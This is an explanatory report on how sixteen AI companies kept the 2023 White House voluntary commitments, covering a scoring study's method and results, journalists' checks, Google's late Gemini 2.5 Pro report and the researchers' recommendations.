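The detailed text doesn't define what counts as keeping a promise, so Wang and colleagues had to set their own standard. They turned phrases from the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, two to seven for each promise, with written criteria for a yes. They scored 16 companies on every question and weighted the questions equally, so the promise of public reports, with seven questions, affects a company's total far more than the promise about flaws reported by outsiders, with two.

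The researchers accepted only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, blog posts, usage policies and model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities, limits and tests). They ignored leaks and press reports. They collected each company's main documents by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for others. When the two scorers disagreed, all four researchers settled the score. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

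Red-teaming, for example, had three questions, each worth one point. For the first point, a company had to describe tests by its own staff that covered misuse, societal risks and national security. For the second, it had to describe an organised exercise by outside experts. For the third, its tests had to cover all five risk areas in the promise.

| Company | Own tests | Outside tests | All five areas | Score |
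|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, described in its report on o1 | Yes, through a network of outside experts | Yes | 100% |
| Google | Yes, by a company-wide red team | Yes, by independent groups and at a public event | No, nothing on tool use | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes, by its staff | No evidence | No, nothing on self-replication or tool use | 33% |
| Cohere | No evidence | Yes, at a public event | No evidence | 33% |
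| Adobe | No, it ran tests but did not make clear which risks they covered | No, only a bug bounty and similar contacts | No evidence | 0% |

Cohere earned its only red-teaming point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event at DEF CON in August 2023. IBM worked with an outside firm to test its Granite models but earned nothing for it, because it had published too little about the work. A company could earn the point by using either a crowd of volunteers or a few specialists, so the scores don't show what "external" testing meant.

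The researchers also seem to have applied the third question unevenly. They denied Google the point because it had not described tests of tool use, but their stated reason for giving Anthropic the point doesn't mention tool use.

### Results for each promise

| Promise | Average score | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Marking content | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because they made no audio or images |
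| Public reports | 64% | All sixteen described their models' abilities, but only five published results of adversarial tests |
| Societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 53% | All sixteen had joined a federal AI safety consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
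| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for covering all five risk areas |
| AI for society's challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Model weights | 23% | Ten companies scored zero |

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues give a lower average for model weights than in their tables, 17%, and say that eleven companies scored zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers did not believe developed frontier models. They gave it all three points by default in their tables, but the figures in the abstract match a count in which it got none. Leaving Palantir out gives 18%, so 17% is the better guide.

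The overall average varies too. Wang and colleagues put it at 54% in the abstract of the published conference paper and at 52% in the abstract on the publisher's website. The 480 scores average 53.3%. Companies received about 35 of the points because a question did not apply to them, and without those questions the average falls to about 50%.

Default points inflated the score for marking content more than any other score. But the eight companies that did make audio or images still averaged about 84%, higher than for any other promise. Apple was the exception, with a score of zero. It said it intended to label AI-generated images in their metadata but had not shown that it was doing so.

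The 64% for public reports also makes the companies look better than their reports warrant. Companies could earn points by describing what their models do well, which helps sell the models, and by listing forbidden uses, which most companies do in their terms of service anyway. Only five companies published safety tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons. Google described three kinds of outside testing without giving the results.

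The low score for outside reports of flaws is partly a result of Wang and colleagues' method. They asked separately about new bounties and extensions of existing ones, although the promise requires only one or the other, so Google scored 50% for extending its existing programme. Under the promise's wording, eight of the sixteen companies showed that they had kept it.

Only Palantir got full marks on model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft came next, with two points out of three. Anthropic was the only one to indicate that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

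The seven companies that signed in July averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The researchers counted membership as sharing information, which added two points, or about 7 percentage points, but this explains only a small part of the gap.

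Signing early probably didn't matter much in itself. Inflection was the only July signatory outside the Frontier Model Forum, and it scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the July group's businesses better. Large developers also have more staff to write long safety reports.

### Why a zero is not a breach

A company can keep most of the commitments without telling anyone. The exceptions are public reporting and red-teaming. Wang and colleagues overlook the second, but the White House text also commits companies to disclose their testing procedures, so silence about red-teaming is harder to excuse than silence about model weights.

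A company could do more than its score suggests. Amazon, for example, earned no point for outside red-teaming. Four weeks after the researchers' cut-off, Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon to questions from the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote that Amazon had worked with other companies to develop red-teaming methods for its Nova models, using their expertise in subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. She did not say who had carried out the tests, so Amazon might not have earned the point even if it had published the reply in time.

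The Brennan Center published Schrantz's email together with a reply from Google that went through the promises one by one. On model weights, Google wrote that it developed and stored its models within its own infrastructure, protected by central security teams. It listed a security framework and a new industry coalition but did not say who could use the weights or how it would detect an employee stealing them, two of the three things the researchers had looked for.

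Some of the zero scores may be for models that the commitments never covered. The researchers scored each company's flagship model without deciding whether it was powerful enough to fall under the scope clause. For Microsoft, they chose Phi-4, a small model far from the most powerful in the industry.

The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose to credit a helpful step even when a company was doing something else that worked against it.

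The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without the promises, because the researchers had no scores from before July 2023 and no comparable group of companies that had not signed. Some of the conduct they credited was older than the promises. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned their only red-teaming point for work at DEF CON, a month before they signed. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through a task force described in a 2019 source.

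### Two checks after one year

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise. All but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found that companies had adopted technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarking and had invested in safety research, but there was less evidence of progress on information sharing, reporting of flaws by outsiders, and public reporting.

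The two assessments mostly agree, but they differ on public reports, which had the second-highest average in the later study. Much of the difference is probably because companies could easily earn points for describing abilities and forbidden uses. Heikkilä also had less evidence, since she relied on brief answers from the companies and comments from outside researchers.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, from the same month, was more critical. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told the newsletter that most companies were technically meeting most of the promises, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all had bug bounties, but these excluded jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). He thought the promise was worded so vaguely that these programmes arguably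 complied.

He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta confirmed that it ran no specific test for this but said it assessed whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be a precursor to self-replication. Meta thus admitted leaving out one of the five subjects the July text lists. It could still argue that the promise required "significant attention" to self-replication and that testing a related ability was enough.

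Stein-Perlman said that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for the programme because they understood it to include them. Their source dates from 2023, so a policy change after July 2024 cannot explain the disagreement. If Stein-Perlman was right, OpenAI could lose two points and fall from 83% to 77%, level with Google.

OpenAI had also rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a single week, according to a Washington Post report that Transformer cited. An OpenAI whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Even so, OpenAI did not clearly break the promise, which sets no minimum testing time.

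Grant Fergusson of EPIC told the newsletter that companies had "put together the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through. But he acknowledged that poor transparency made compliance hard to track, so his judgement rests partly on a lack of visible evidence.

### The argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro is still the clearest apparent breach, and much of the company's defence depended on what counts as a release. Anyone could use the model for free from 25 March 2025, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published a report because it considered the release "experimental".

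Google then made this a general policy. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card*, dated 16 April 2025, Google said it would publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, after making the family generally available. It planned separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals.

The White House promise covers "all new significant model public releases" in scope, according to the wording Transformer quoted, and has no exception for experiments or previews. The model was public in the ordinary sense, since anyone could use it for free, and Google described it in its model card as the company's most advanced for complex tasks. Google broke the promise if a report has to be available when people start using a model, but arguably kept it if the report can follow weeks later. The promise is meant to ensure that users learn about a model's limitations, which supports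 the stricter reading.

Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had carried out its safety tests before the release. By that account, it had done the promised testing and was late only in telling the public. Kevin Bankston saw another problem with Google's policy of issuing one report per model family, according to Kahn and Nolan. He said the reports might leave out versions that Google later fine-tuned for work such as coding or cybersecurity. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably.

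The British lawmakers who accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, set a fixed timetable for reports, and name its outside testers. These changes would also have settled most of the argument over the White House promise. Nolan reported that Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments.

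### Removing and reaffirming the promises

In March 2025 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, reported that Anthropic had deleted the 2023 commitments from its website. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Wang and colleagues' study, published that August, still directed readers to Anthropic's page on its commitments, so the removal may have been partial or temporary.

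Deleting a promise from a website makes it harder for customers to find and could weaken a legal case that the company was still making it, though it doesn't withdraw the promise. By contrast, Amazon and Google had both told the Brennan Center two months earlier that their work continued in line with the commitments.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge from its own safety policy to stop training a model, and not to deploy it, if the company could not guarantee adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", Futurism reported. The White House commitments contain no such rule, so Anthropic did not break them. But Kaplan's reasoning could apply to any burdensome voluntary promise that rivals haven't made or aren't keeping.

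### How the 2023 complaints look against this record

The critics who called the promises vague were right that companies could do very little and still claim to have kept them. A week of testing, a bug bounty that excluded jailbreaks and a report published weeks after the model were all arguably enough. Those who complained that nobody would check were largely right too, because the outside researchers and journalists who eventually did check had to rely mostly on what companies chose to tell them.

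The record gives less support to the claim that all the companies were already doing what they promised. Eight of the sixteen could not show a bug bounty that covered their AI systems, and companies have little reason to hide one, since it works only if outsiders know about it. The claim is much more accurate for OpenAI and Anthropic than for Apple or Nvidia.

On the public evidence, companies did better on watermarking than on any other promise, though DeepLearning.AI had predicted it would be the only difficult one. Google went beyond its promise by extending SynthID, its watermarking tool, to text from the Gemini app. But the researchers checked whether companies had such systems, not whether the watermarks survived editing, so the doubts experts raised in 2023 about robustness remain.

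Wang and colleagues scored companies only on what they had promised, so a company could score 100% without disclosing its training data, paying artists or testing a hiring tool. Complaints about what the promises left out have to be judged on other evidence.

### What the researchers recommended

The first of Wang and colleagues' three recommendations for future promises was to state a specific goal for each promise and the evidence that would show a company had met it. Roose and Kloczko had wanted much the same in 2023.

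They also recommended writing different promises for companies with different roles. Few critics had asked for this in 2023, but it would make wider coverage, which Warner and Venkatasubramanian wanted, more practical. For example, a hospital software firm could promise to test its product on patients' records instead of promising to guard model weights it doesn't have. The White House had already done some of this in September 2024, when Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties in promises on sexual images.

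Their third recommendation was to let the public verify what companies had done, for instance through six-month reports similar to the interim reports Morar and Trivedi had proposed. Unlike Morar and Trivedi, they did not propose an auditor, so each company would still be assessing its own work.

The three recommendations would make broken promises easier to find, but they include no penalty. A company could report after six months that it had done nothing about one of its promises and face only whatever criticism followed.
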